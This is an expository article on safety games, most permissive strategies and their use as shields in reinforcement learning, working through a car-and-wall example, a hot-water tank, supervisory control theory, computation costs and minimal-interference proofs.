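# Most permissive strategies in safety games and their use as shields in reinforcement learning

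## What are safety games and shields?

A safety game is a two-player game between a controller and its environment. The controller wins if play never enters a bad state; otherwise the environment wins. Computer scientists use these games to work out how a machine can avoid bad states whatever its environment does. For example, a valve controller might have to keep a tank from overflowing, or a drone might have to keep clear of buildings in a gusty wind. In machine learning, these games also supply the rules for shields. A shield is a component that restricts or corrects an agent's actions at run time so that a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen, holds both during and after learning.

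### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in the opening chapter of *Reinforcement Learning* that the agent is not told which actions are right. It must try actions to find out which earn the most reward, and an action may affect rewards that arrive much later.

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward for each step. The probabilities of the possible next states depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to 1, sets how much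 later rewards count.

At the start the agent knows neither the probabilities nor the rewards. If it only repeated what had worked so far, it would miss anything better, so it must also explore by taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict. A bad experiment in a board game loses one game, but on a road it may wreck a car. Designers can subtract reward for accidents, and this helps, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that it does not guarantee safety, even once the agent has stopped exploring and always takes the action it believes is best.

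Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, show the problem on a small scale by training agents in simulated grid worlds. In one world, which had slippery tiles next to lava, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for sliding into the lava. Averaged over five runs, the agent without a shield learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept sliding into the lava throughout training. In a second world, where an adversary could catch the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to keep away and its reward stayed low. A heavier penalty might well have made the first agent more careful, but the agent would still have had to slide into the lava to learn about the penalty.

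### A car and a wall

In a small invented example, a car drives towards a wall. Its state is a pair (d, v), where d is the number of free cells between the car and the wall, from 0 to 10, and v is the car's speed in cells per step, from 0 to 3. Each step runs as follows.

1. The controller brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates, which changes v by −1, 0 or +1. It cannot brake at speed 0 or accelerate at speed 3.
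2. The car moves forward by its new speed.
3. If the new speed is above 0, the car slips 0 or 1 further cell.

The car crashes if d falls below 0. The game has 44 ordinary states and one bad state, the crash. If the car is standing still at d = 10 and accelerates, its speed becomes 1 and it moves one cell to d = 9, or two cells to d = 8 if it slips. The car has no reverse gear, so d never increases. At speed 0, the car stays where it is until the controller accelerates.

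The rules don't specify what decides whether the car slips. If it slips with a known probability, say one time in ten, then adding a reward makes the example an MDP. If nobody has measured the probability, or nobody wants to risk a car on the measurement, a second player can decide instead, and this player may always pick the outcome that is worse for the car. Könighofer and colleagues turn an MDP into a game in this way, by replacing the transition probabilities with choices by the environment. They also drop the rewards, because safety depends only on which states are bad and where each move can lead.

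### The game, defined

A safety game has a finite set of states, including a starting state and a set of bad states, along with a set of actions for the controller, a set of responses for the environment, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state, action and response. In each round, the controller picks an action, the environment responds, and the game moves to the next state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, a lecture by Alechina and Logan, uses this order. It suits the car example because the driver must choose a speed before finding out whether the road is slippery. In some other formulations, the environment starts the round with an observation and the controller then responds.

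The resulting sequence of states is called a play. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the path of a token that the players move from one point of a graph to the next. Plays are infinite because the controller must stay safe forever. The controller wins a play if none of its states is bad.

After each history of play, a strategy gives the controller a non-empty set of allowed actions, and the controller may take any of them. In most of game theory, a strategy gives a single action instead. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, in *Permissive strategies*, use sets so that they can compare strategies by how much each one allows. A strategy is deterministic if every set has exactly one member, and memoryless if the set depends only on the current state. "Brake when moving, otherwise keep" is both. "Do anything, but accelerate no more than twice in all"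 is neither, because the controller usually has several options and has to remember how often it has accelerated.

The behaviours of a strategy are all the plays that can occur when the controller takes only allowed actions. Even a deterministic strategy usually has several, one for each way the environment can respond. A strategy is winning from a state if every behaviour that starts there avoids the bad states, so a single losing play disqualifies it, however rare that play is. For example, "Brake when moving, otherwise keep" is winning from d = 10, v = 3 because the car covers at most three cells in the first step and two in the second, and then stops.

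The winning region is the set of states from which the controller has a winning strategy. From any state outside it, the environment can force play into a bad state. This follows from determinacy, the property that one of the two players always has a winning strategy. Safety games have this property because the players take turns and see everything, and Bertrand and colleagues state it for a much wider class of games. Determinacy can fail when players move at the same time, as in rock-paper-scissors, where no fixed way of playing beats every opponent.

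### Too late to brake

At d = 4 and v = 3, the car has four free cells in front of it and cannot crash in the next step. Even if it keeps its speed and slips, it covers four cells and ends the step at d = 0, still moving at speed 3, which the rules do not count as a crash. A monitor that checked only one step ahead would therefore allow every available action.

Now follow the play further. Suppose the controller brakes.

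- The speed falls to 2. The car moves two cells and slips one, which leaves it at d = 1, v = 2.
- The controller brakes again and the speed falls to 1. The car moves one cell and slips one, so d = −1, a crash.

Keeping the speed at the first step is worse, because the car then crashes even if it never slips. It moves at least three cells and has at most one left, still at speed 3. Even if it brakes at the next step, it must move two cells. The controller has no other options, since the car is already at top speed and cannot accelerate. The state d = 4, v = 3 therefore lies outside the winning region, although it is not itself a bad state.

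Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues make the same point in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) with the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to slow down long before the edge, when no sensor could yet detect anything abnormal. To stay safe, it must avoid every state from which the fall can no longer be prevented, and solving the game is a way to find those states.

Here, a crash "can no longer be prevented" if the controller cannot rule it out, however unlikely it is. At d = 4, v = 3, a controller that brakes both times hits the wall only if the car slips both times. If each slip has an independent probability of one in ten, the probability of a crash is one in a hundred, but the state still counts the same as one where a crash is certain.

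### Why treat the environment as an opponent?

Modelling the environment as an opponent, even when it consists only of roads and wind, gives a strong guarantee. A strategy that wins against an opponent also wins against chance, because a random environment can only produce plays that the opponent could have chosen. This holds whatever the probabilities are, even if nobody knows them. Könighofer and colleagues mention the lack of data as one reason to use such a model. Sometimes the environment also contains other agents whose plans the designer cannot predict, such as a second drone in the same airspace.

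A worst-case model treats a freak accident the same as an everyday event, so the controller may have to give up a great deal to guard against something that hardly ever happens. In some settings, no strategy wins at all. If other aircraft may behave in any way, a drone cannot rule out a collision, except perhaps by staying on the ground. Engineers then have to accept a small risk and go back to using probabilities. In the car example, the environment can add at most one cell per step, so the controller can stay safe by braking early enough.

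### Shields

The first shields were for hardware. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) proposed attaching a small component, the shield, to circuits too complex to verify in full. The shield monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output when it would break one of a few critical rules. One of their examples is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. A shield that always showed red in all directions would satisfy both rules but stop all traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore required that the combined system obey the rules and that the shield change the circuit's output only when necessary and as little as possible.

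Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with a learning agent instead of the circuit. A shield can be placed at either of two points in the learning loop.

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of the actions allowed in the current state, and the agent makes the final choice from that list. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it with an allowed one if it is disallowed. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shields. A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that can take the list as an extra input. A post-shield works with any algorithm, even one that has finished training, but its corrections can lead the agent to credit a reward to the wrong action.

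Both kinds use a map that assigns a set of allowed actions to each situation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a map to define the shielded policy. If π(s) is the action that the agent's policy picks in state s, and ∇(s) is the set of actions that the shield allows there, then the shielded policy must take π(s) whenever it belongs to ∇(s), and otherwise some member of ∇(s). The map has the same form as a memoryless strategy in the sense above, which is why safety games are useful for building shields.

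Solving a game requires a model, but the real environment is usually too large to model in full, or partly unknown. The game therefore uses an abstraction, which is a finite and conservative model of the environment. The abstraction may leave out anything that doesn't affect safety, but it must include every course of events that can really occur. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank whose heater uses more or less energy depending on the water level. The abstraction leaves out energy use, which the agent has to learn, and includes the inflow only as a range of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open.

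The rules for the car are also an abstraction. They leave out the fuel, the passengers and the purpose of the trip, and they reduce the state of the road to a slip of 0 or 1 cell. If a real car could slip two cells on ice, a strategy that wins in the model might drive it into the wall. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield will not keep the agent out of a state that the model wrongly marks as harmless.

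The agent pursues reward and doesn't need to know what is safe or avoid risk, because the shield enforces safety. The shield doesn't use the reward or any information about how the agent learns. The environment can behave in any way the abstraction permits.

A shield must forbid enough actions to keep the car safe while leaving the agent enough freedom to learn. Suppose the car stands at d = 10 and the agent accelerates three times in a row. If the car never slips, it passes through d = 9 and d = 7 and reaches d = 4 with speed 3, where the environment can force a crash whatever the agent does. The shield therefore has to block the third acceleration. At d = 7, v = 2, the agent can still brake or keep its speed and have room to stop afterwards. A shield that never let the car move would also prevent crashes, but the agent would not learn to drive.

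## What is a most permissive strategy, and why does every safety game have one?

Many strategies keep the car from hitting the wall, and some forbid far more than others. A shield designer wants the one that forbids least. To know whether such a strategy exists, we need a way to compare strategies, and then we need to check whether a single strategy forbids no more than any other.

### Comparing strategies

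Bernet and colleagues compare strategies by the plays that can occur under them. Write Beh(s, σ) for the behaviours of a strategy σ from a state s. Then σ *subsumes* another strategy τ if

Beh(s, τ) ⊆ Beh(s, σ) for every state s.

This means that any play possible under τ is also possible under σ, from every starting state. By convention, Bernet and colleagues set Beh(s, σ) to the empty set if σ does not win from s, so only plays from states where a strategy wins count in the comparison. Without this convention, the strategy that allows every action would subsume all others, even though it allows crashes.

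Here are three strategies for the car. All of them brake at speeds 2 and 3.

- *Parked* is the familiar "Brake when moving, otherwise keep".
- *Hopping* does the same, but at speed 0 it also allows accelerating if d is at least 2.
- *Rolling* does the same as Parked, but at speed 1 it also allows keeping the speed if d is at least 2.

Hopping and Rolling both subsume Parked, but neither subsumes the other, because only Hopping lets the car set off from a standstill and only Rolling lets it hold its speed at d = 10, v = 1. A strategy that allows both of these moves as well subsumes all three and is still safe.

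A *most permissive strategy* is a winning strategy that subsumes every other winning strategy.

One can also compare strategies by the actions they allow in each state. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, define the most permissive shield as the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state. For memoryless strategies that win from the whole winning region, comparing actions gives the same result as comparing plays, as long as the next state determines which action the controller took. This holds in the car game, because each action leads to a different speed. The first step of play from a state then shows which actions the strategy allows there, and a strategy that allows more actions in every state also allows more plays.

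The comparisons can give different results when only some starting states count. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) compares behaviours from the initial states alone. Suppose the car always starts at d = 10 with speed 0. As we will see, no safe strategy can bring this car to speed 3, so the actions a safe strategy allows at speed 3 don't affect its behaviours. Two strategies can therefore be equal in this order even though their tables of allowed actions differ.

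*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example of the same effect. In a system where event c₂ can happen only after event c₁, one controller always forbids c₂ and another forbids it only after c₁. The second controller formally allows more, but the same sequences of events can occur under both.

A most permissive strategy is the *greatest* winning strategy in the order, because it subsumes every winning strategy. Being *maximal* is a weaker condition. A winning strategy is maximal if no other winning strategy allows everything it allows and something more. For example, suppose a shelf can hold 10 kg and there are three boxes weighing 4, 5 and 7 kg. The shelf can carry the two lighter boxes together or the heaviest one alone. Both loads are maximal because neither leaves room for another box, but there is no greatest load because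 neither contains the other.

Authors use "maximally permissive" in both senses. Ehlers and colleagues mean only that no strictly more permissive controller exists. They note that this definition allows several such controllers, then prove that there is just one. Wen and colleagues require a maximally permissive strategy to include all winning strategies. This makes the strategy unique, up to differences that don't affect behaviour, but its existence still has to be proved. In safety games both definitions give the same behaviours. They may not in other kinds of game, so it helps to check which definition an author is using.

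### Solving the car game

Finding the most permissive strategy starts with computing the winning region. The algorithm begins with the set W of all states that are not bad. It then repeatedly deletes any state from which, whichever action the controller picks, the environment has a response that leads out of W. When no more states can be deleted, W is the winning region.

Bernet and colleagues describe the procedure for a graph in which each point belongs to either the controller or the environment. They delete a controller point if all its successors lie outside W, and an environment point if at least one does. The rule above combines the controller's action and the environment's response into a single step.

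The car game starts with 44 states in W.

- **Round one** deletes 5 states. At speed 2, the best the controller can do is brake to speed 1, and the car may then cover two cells. That is too far from d = 0 or d = 1. At speed 3, braking brings the speed down to 2 and the car may cover three cells, which is too far from d = 0, 1 or 2.
- **Round two** deletes 2 states, d = 3 and d = 4 at speed 3. Braking there cannot cause an immediate crash, but the car may end the step at speed 2 with d = 0 or d = 1, and round one has deleted both of those states.
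- **Round three** deletes nothing. At d = 5, v = 3, for example, braking takes the car to d = 3 or d = 2 at speed 2, and it can still stop from either.

This leaves 37 states. Every state with speed 0 or 1 remains, because the controller can always make the car stand still in the next step.

The most permissive strategy now allows an action if every possible outcome lies in W. In the car game, this depends only on the new speed and d.

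| New speed | Most cells the car can cover | Free cells it needs afterwards | Allowed if d is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The third column gives the smallest d at which a state with that speed survived, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

When d = 6 and v = 2, the strategy allows braking to speed 1, which needs two free cells, and keeping speed 2, which needs five. It forbids accelerating to speed 3 because that needs nine. Accelerating would leave the car at d = 3 or d = 2 with speed 3, and the environment could force a crash from either position.

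The table also shows why a car that starts from a standstill at d = 10 never reaches speed 3. It would need nine free cells, but after two accelerations it has at most seven.

The rules of the game allow 94 state-action pairs in the 37 winning states, and the most permissive strategy keeps 71 of them. The 23 pairs it forbids all involve keeping the speed or accelerating, so braking is always allowed. In 11 of the states only one action remains, and in the other 26 the agent has a choice. Picking one allowed action for each state gives about 1.7 billion possible deterministic, memoryless strategies, all of which avoid crashing.

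Bernet and colleagues give two practical reasons for wanting so much choice. First, equipment sometimes fails temporarily. If the brake jams for one step at d = 6, v = 2, a controller that allows only braking has no action left, while one that allows every safe action can keep its speed and brake a step later. Second, designers often refine a controller after first computing it. If the first version rules out most of the safe behaviours, it may rule out the one needed to meet a later requirement.

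### Why the strategy wins and leaves nothing out

Bernet and colleagues prove that in every safety game, as with the car, the strategy that allows exactly the actions that keep play in W is winning and memoryless, and subsumes every other winning strategy. The proof has three steps.

First, the controller cannot win from a deleted state. The procedure deletes a state only when the environment can respond to every action there by moving to a bad state or to a state deleted earlier. If the environment always responds this way, each step leads to a state that left W earlier than the current one, so play reaches a bad state after finitely many steps.

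Second, the strategy wins from every state in W. Each of these states survived, so it has at least one action that keeps play in W whatever the environment does. The set of allowed actions is therefore never empty. Every allowed action keeps play in W, which contains no bad state, so no behaviour of the strategy reaches one. The strategy is memoryless because it depends only on the current state.

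Third, the strategy includes every other winning strategy. Suppose a winning strategy τ, in a play that had so far stayed in W, allowed an action that could take play out of W. The environment could choose the response that leaves W and then force play into a bad state whatever τ did next, so τ would not be winning. Every action that τ allows during its own play therefore keeps play in W, and the most permissive strategy allows all such actions.

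The third step puts no limit on the memory of τ, so even a controller that remembers the past cannot safely allow actions that the most permissive strategy forbids, though it may forbid additional ones.

The order of the deletions doesn't matter, because a state that qualifies for deletion still qualifies after others are deleted. W is a *greatest fixpoint*, the largest set of states, none of them bad, that the deletion rule leaves unchanged. If the procedure deletes the starting state, no strategy wins from there. The proof places no conditions on the strategy outside W, since no winning behaviour goes there.

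Some requirements depend on past events. For example, to enforce "accelerate no more than twice in all", the designer has to add a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2, which triples the number of states to 132, and treat a third acceleration as a bad state. The most permissive strategy is again memoryless on this larger game, but in the original game it needs memory to store the counter's value. Ehlers and colleagues use the same method in a general form, combining the system with an automaton, a small machine that reads the events one by one and tracks whether the requirement still holds.

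### Why safe strategies combine

Another way to construct the most permissive strategy is to allow, in each state, every action that at least one winning strategy allows. Brorholt and colleagues state that the most permissive shield for a given safety property is unique and that, in each state, it allows an action if at least one shield does.

Combining winning strategies is safe because any safety violation happens at a particular step. Suppose the controller keeps switching between two strategies that both win from every state in W. Each action it takes belongs to a strategy that wins from the current state, so the next state is also in W, and no step can violate safety.

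The argument requires strategies that win from every state in W. Otherwise, their union can fail to win, even in a safety game. Two strategies for a car that starts from a standstill at d = 10 illustrate this.

- One keeps the car at speed 0 and allows every action at all other speeds.
- The other accelerates from speed 0 if d is at least 2, and brakes whenever the car is moving.

Both strategies are safe from this starting state. The first allows any action when the car is moving, but under it the car never moves. Their union lets the car set off, as the second strategy does, and then do anything, as the first does, so the car can drive into the wall.

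Ehlers and colleagues describe the same trap, using two controllers that are each safe alone but unsafe together. Before combining controllers, they change each one so that it forbids everything it can after any history that could not have occurred under its own control. This does not affect how the controller behaves alone. They then prove that the union of such controllers is safe, even when there are infinitely many. The infinite case matters because a game usually has infinitely many strategies with memory. Brorholt and colleagues avoid the trap by defining shields so that they must be safe from every winning state.

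Mixing strategies in this way can violate a requirement that something must eventually happen. Two strategies may each reach a goal, but a controller that keeps switching between them may never reach it. Bernet and colleagues also prove a converse, that a game with a most permissive strategy is essentially a safety game.

### Supervisory control

Control engineers were looking for most permissive controllers in the 1980s, well before anyone built a shield. Ramadge and Wonham founded *supervisory control*, which deals with systems whose state changes when separate events occur, such as a robot picking up a part or a machine finishing a job. A *supervisor* monitors the events in the system being controlled, called the *plant*, and after each one specifies which events may come next. Some events are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor cannot forbid them.

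Ehlers and colleagues illustrate this with a coffee machine that can grind beans, brew and pour. A customer can press the button at any time, so that event is uncontrollable. The machine should follow one of two recipes: grind once and brew twice, or grind twice and brew three times. After the button press, the supervisor allows grinding and forbids brewing and pouring. After one round of grinding, it allows the machine either to grind again or to brew, because both recipes are still possible, and the machine's next step determines the recipe. After a second round, it forbids grinding. If grinding were uncontrollable, no supervisor could prevent a third round, so none would meet the requirement.

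A supervisor can forbid events but cannot force them, so Ehlers and colleagues compare it to a parent. The plant picks one of the permitted events, just as a learning agent picks an action from the list that a pre-shield provides. Ehlers and colleagues also explain why the field wants supervisors to be permissive. If safety were the only requirement, an engineer could take the supervisor that forbids everything it can and check whether it is safe. If it isn't, no other supervisor is, because the others all allow at least as much. If it is safe, that may well be because it has halted the plant.

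Wonham and Ramadge stated their theory in terms of *languages*, which here are sets of event sequences. A language is *controllable* if uncontrollable events cannot lead out of it. *Learning-based Formal Synthesis of Cooperative Multi-agent Systems* (2017) gives the standard definition. Let L(G) be the set of all sequences that the plant G can produce, let Σᵤ be the set of uncontrollable events, and let L̄ be the language L together with the beginnings of all its sequences. Then L is controllable if

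L̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ L̄.

L̄Σᵤ is the set of sequences formed by adding one uncontrollable event to the end of a sequence in L̄. The condition means that if an uncontrollable event can follow a permitted sequence, the longer sequence must also be permitted.

In the car game, braking, keeping and accelerating are controllable events, and a slip is uncontrollable. The language of all sequences without a crash is not controllable, because some of them take the car to d = 1, v = 2 and end with the controller braking there, and a slip can then cause a crash. The supervisor therefore has to cut such sequences off earlier, while it can still forbid a controllable event.

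When the desired language is not controllable, engineers look for the largest controllable language inside it, the *supremal controllable sublanguage*. It exists because a union of controllable languages is controllable, by the same argument as for combining safe strategies. Wonham and Ramadge (1987), in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, also showed how to compute it. They start from the desired language, K₀ = L, and repeatedly apply an operator Ω, so that Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ). The supremal controllable sublanguage is the largest fixpoint of Ω. The calculation finishes after finitely many rounds if a finite automaton can recognise the languages involved. The rounds of deletion in the car game work the same way, but on sets of states instead of sets of sequences.

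Supervisory control usually requires more than safety. A supervisor must also be *non-blocking*, which means that the plant can always still finish its task, such as delivering the cup of coffee, although it might never do so. Ehlers and colleagues prove that if any supervisor is both safe and non-blocking, there is a unique most permissive one. Combining non-blocking supervisors also preserves this property, because the combination still allows every way to finish that any one of them allows. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024) extends the union argument to supervisors that can also force certain events to happen, and again obtains a most permissive one.

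Engineers who work on *hybrid systems*, which mix continuous motion with discrete switching, often speak of the "least restrictive" controller. A real car is one example of a hybrid system, since its position changes smoothly while a controller switches between braking and accelerating. The least restrictive controller allows any input well inside the winning region and restricts inputs only at the boundary, where the wrong one would carry the system out. One way to compute it is to divide the continuous states into finitely many blocks and solve the problem on the blocks. Each block contains many continuous states, so the same action can lead from one block to several others. In the 1990s, control theorists adapted the supremal controllable sublanguage to models with this kind of uncertainty.

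### What it costs to compute

If a safety game is already written out as a graph, computing its most permissive strategy takes time at most proportional to the number of edges, m. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023) give this O(m) bound in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*.

A program can run the deletion procedure faster by storing a count of each state's remaining actions instead of checking every state again in every round. When it deletes a state, it follows the edges leading to that state backward, removes the actions those edges belong to, and lowers the counts. It then deletes any state whose count has dropped to zero. The program handles each edge only a fixed number of times. The car game has 198 edges, counting each possible outcome of each action in its 44 states.

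Once the program has found the winning region, one more pass over the edges gives all the allowed actions. Finding even a single winning strategy takes time of the same order in the worst case, so computing the most permissive one adds little time. In practice, a solver that needs only one strategy may be able to stop before exploring the whole graph. In *Compositional Supervisory Control via Reactive Synthesis and Automated Planning*, Ciolek, Braberman and colleagues make this kind of trade of permissiveness for speed in systems built from many components, looking for supervisors that work but need not be maximally permissive.

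The main difficulty is the size of the graph. Brorholt and colleagues note that the amount of computation needed to construct a shield grows exponentially with the number of state variables. One car in the example has 44 ordinary states. Two such cars, each with its own distance and speed, have 1,936 combined states, and five have about 165 million.

A short requirement can also produce a very large graph. Engineers often write requirements in *linear temporal logic*, which adds words such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. To solve the game, a program first turns the formula into an automaton and combines it with the model. Wen and colleagues report that the worst-case time is in general doubly exponential even for safety formulas, as it is for the full logic. The doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ), for example, is 65,536 at n = 4 and more than four billion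 at n = 5.

Many safety requirements are much simpler than that. Wen and colleagues describe formulas that combine a condition on the start of play with a condition that must hold at every step, where each condition involves only the present and the next state. "The car never crashes" has this form. They state that one can compute a memoryless most permissive strategy for such formulas in time linear in the number of transitions and the size of the formula.

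The computation was timed on a game in which two robots take turns on a square grid. The environment's robot must move to a neighbouring cell on every turn. The controller's robot may move or stay put, but must never share a cell with the environment's robot. The program slugs extracted the most permissive strategy on a laptop with a 2.4 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory.

| Grid | States left in the game | Extraction time |
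|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 120 | 0.10 s |
| 4 × 4 | 432 | 0.21 s |
| 5 × 5 | 1,120 | 2.20 s |
| 6 × 6 | 2,400 | 19.40 s |
| 8 × 8 | 7,840 | 30.29 s |
| 10 × 10 | 19,440 | 300.00 s |

Under this strategy, the controller's robot must not end its move directly next to the other robot, because the other robot could then step onto it.

From the smallest grid to the largest, the number of states grew 162-fold and the time 3,000-fold. The linear bound also depends on the size of the formula, which has a separate clause for every cell, and this probably explains part of the gap. Five minutes is acceptable for a calculation that runs only once, before the robot starts to learn, and the learning itself took almost 13 minutes on the same grid. But a 10 × 10 grid with two robots is very small, and the trend in the table suggests that the time would grow quickly on larger grids.

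### How to store it

In a safety game, a strategy that allows sets of actions is not much larger than one that names a single action. The most permissive strategy is memoryless, so a table with one yes-or-no entry for each state and action is enough to store it. For the car, this table has 132 entries, including those for losing states and for actions that the rules don't offer.

If the strategy forbids few moves, listing those takes less space than listing the moves it permits. Anand and colleagues describe the most permissive strategy by listing the edges by which the controller could leave the winning region and forbidding all of them. For the car, this replaces 71 permissions with 23 prohibitions.

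Regularities in the game can shrink the description further. More room is never a disadvantage for the car, so the four thresholds 0, 2, 5 and 9 determine every allowed action in the winning region. A *decision tree* uses such patterns by applying a series of tests, such as whether d is at least 5, that lead to a set of allowed actions. Large regions of the state space that share the same set then need only one entry.

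Replacing a decision tree with a smaller one that only approximates it is risky, because a single error could allow an action that leads to a crash. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that computes shields for hybrid systems, and notes that earlier work on decision trees focused on approximating tables. The tool instead turns a given tree into a smaller one that allows exactly the same actions in every state.

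## How does the most permissive strategy become a shield, and does it interfere least?

A program that looked up the car's table of allowed actions at every step would be a simple shield. But designers usually start with a requirement, some knowledge of the environment, and an agent that is about to learn, rather than a finished game. Alshiekh and colleagues showed how to turn the requirement and the knowledge into a game and then build a shield from it. They also proved that this shield interferes as little as possible, given what the designer knows.

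### Building the game

The construction starts from two finite automata. The specification automaton enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the requirement. The other automaton, the abstraction, tracks the environment and enters its own error state if it reads an observation that the model rules out.

The hot-water tank holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. To limit wear, the controller must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds. The specification automaton therefore has to record how recently the valve moved, while the abstraction tracks the water level.

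A state of the game is a pair, with one state from each automaton. Let Q be the states of the specification automaton and F those in which the requirement has held so far. Let Qₘ be the states of the abstraction and Fₘ those in which the environment has behaved as modelled. The safe states of the game are

(F × Qₘ) ∪ (Q × (Qₘ \ Fₘ)).

A pair is safe if the requirement still holds, or if the environment has done something the model rules out. The second case counts some runs that break the requirement as wins for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. Without the second case, the environment could win by adding 50 litres in one second, and no strategy could stop it.

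Alshiekh and colleagues merge all pairs with a failed abstraction into one "paradise" state, from which the controller always wins, and all pairs with a broken requirement into one error state. The resulting tank game has 602 states, which would fit 100 water levels combined with six valve conditions (open or closed, each for one second, two seconds or longer), plus the two merged states. Most of the 602 states are winning.

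A similar approach works for other requirements that depend on the past. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) start from a game whose states are positions only and add limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Speed is a first-order property, acceleration second-order and jerk third-order. A property of order k depends on k + 1 consecutive positions. They prove that the shield must store exactly k of these positions, because each possible next position supplies the last one.

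### From the winning region to the shield

The next step is to compute the winning region W by deleting states, as for the car. In this game the environment moves first in each round. It supplies an observation l, the controller answers with an action a, and the game moves from state g to state δ(g, l, a). The pre-shield gives the agent the list

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

which contains every action that leads back into the winning region. After the agent has chosen, the shield updates its own copy of the game state.

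A post-shield receives the agent's action a and outputs

- a, if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W;
- a′, otherwise, where a′ is an arbitrary but fixed action with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W.

Some agents can rank several actions. The shield then selects the highest-ranked safe action, and it selects an action outside the ranking only if all the ranked actions are unsafe.

Every action that either shield lets through or substitutes keeps play in W, so both shields are correct for the same reason that the most permissive strategy wins. The requirement can therefore fail only after the environment has behaved in a way the abstraction does not allow.

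The tank's thresholds follow from the three-second rule. If the valve opens, up to 6 litres may flow in before it can close again. The level must stay below 100, so the shield forbids opening the valve above level 93. If the valve closes, up to 3 litres may flow out before it can open again, so the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues give these two thresholds, and the other two rows of the table follow from the same arithmetic.

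| Valve, once free to change | Action the shield blocks | Water level |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Opening | Above 93 |
| Closed | Staying closed | 1 |
| Open | Closing | Below 4 |
| Open | Staying open | Above 97 |

From level 4 to level 93, the agent can choose any action once the three seconds have passed, so it has plenty of freedom to learn at which water levels heating uses little energy.

### Why the shield has to block what it blocks

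If the valve closes at level 3, the tank may not run dry. If nobody draws water for a second, the level will still be above 0 when the valve can open again. The shield still blocks closing the valve, and Alshiekh and colleagues prove that it has to.

1. The action a leads out of W. From there the environment can force a violation using only moves that the abstraction permits. Because the requirement is a safety requirement, the violation comes after finitely many steps.
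2. Now imagine an environment that chooses at random, with equal probabilities, among all the moves the abstraction permits. It fits the abstraction and could have produced the history so far, so nothing the agent has observed rules it out.
3. In this environment, each move that the forcing strategy needs has a positive probability. Whatever the agent does after a, there is a positive probability that all these moves occur and the run breaks the requirement.

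A shield that allowed a would therefore fail in at least one environment that fits both the abstraction and the history.

In the car example, the shield blocks accelerating at d = 7, v = 2. In the random environment the car slips half the time, so accelerating would take it to d = 4 or d = 3 at speed 3, with equal probability. Even if it brakes from then on, which is the best response, it crashes with probability 1/4 from d = 4 and 3/4 from d = 3, or 1/2 overall.

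The proof constructs one dangerous environment, but the real one may be much safer. If the tank's inflow never actually exceeds 1 litre per second, opening the valve is safe up to level 96, and the shield blocks it unnecessarily at 94, 95 and 96. The shield therefore interferes minimally only relative to the abstraction. No correct shield based on the same model can allow more, but a more precise model may lead to a more permissive shield.

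### Comparing one shield with another

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, defines minimal interference by comparing shields directly. The *interference set* of a shield S on an agent A, written I(S, A), contains every situation in which S would reject an action that A might choose there. A shield is correct if every agent meets the requirement when it acts under the shield. A correct shield S is *minimally correct* if

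I(S, A) ⊆ I(S′, A) for every agent A and every correct shield S′.

As with "greatest" and "maximal" strategies, this is a strong condition. The shield must do at least as well as every other shield on every agent, so such a shield may not exist. Cano Córdoba shows that none exists for the requirement "take action a at least once", which is not a safety requirement.

If a minimally correct pre-shield exists, it is unique. A minimally correct shield of either kind never interferes with an agent that is safe without it. For any such agent, a shield that allows exactly what the agent might do is correct and never interferes with it, so a minimally correct shield cannot interfere with the agent either.

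Cano Córdoba proves that in every safety game with a winning strategy, the pre-shield that lists the actions of the most permissive strategy is minimally correct. Every post-shield that lets those actions through and takes its replacements from a deterministic winning strategy is also minimally correct.

The proof uses the same argument that shows no winning strategy can allow more than the most permissive one. If another shield allowed an action in a state where the most permissive strategy forbids it, some agent would choose that action and play could leave the winning region, so that shield would not be correct.

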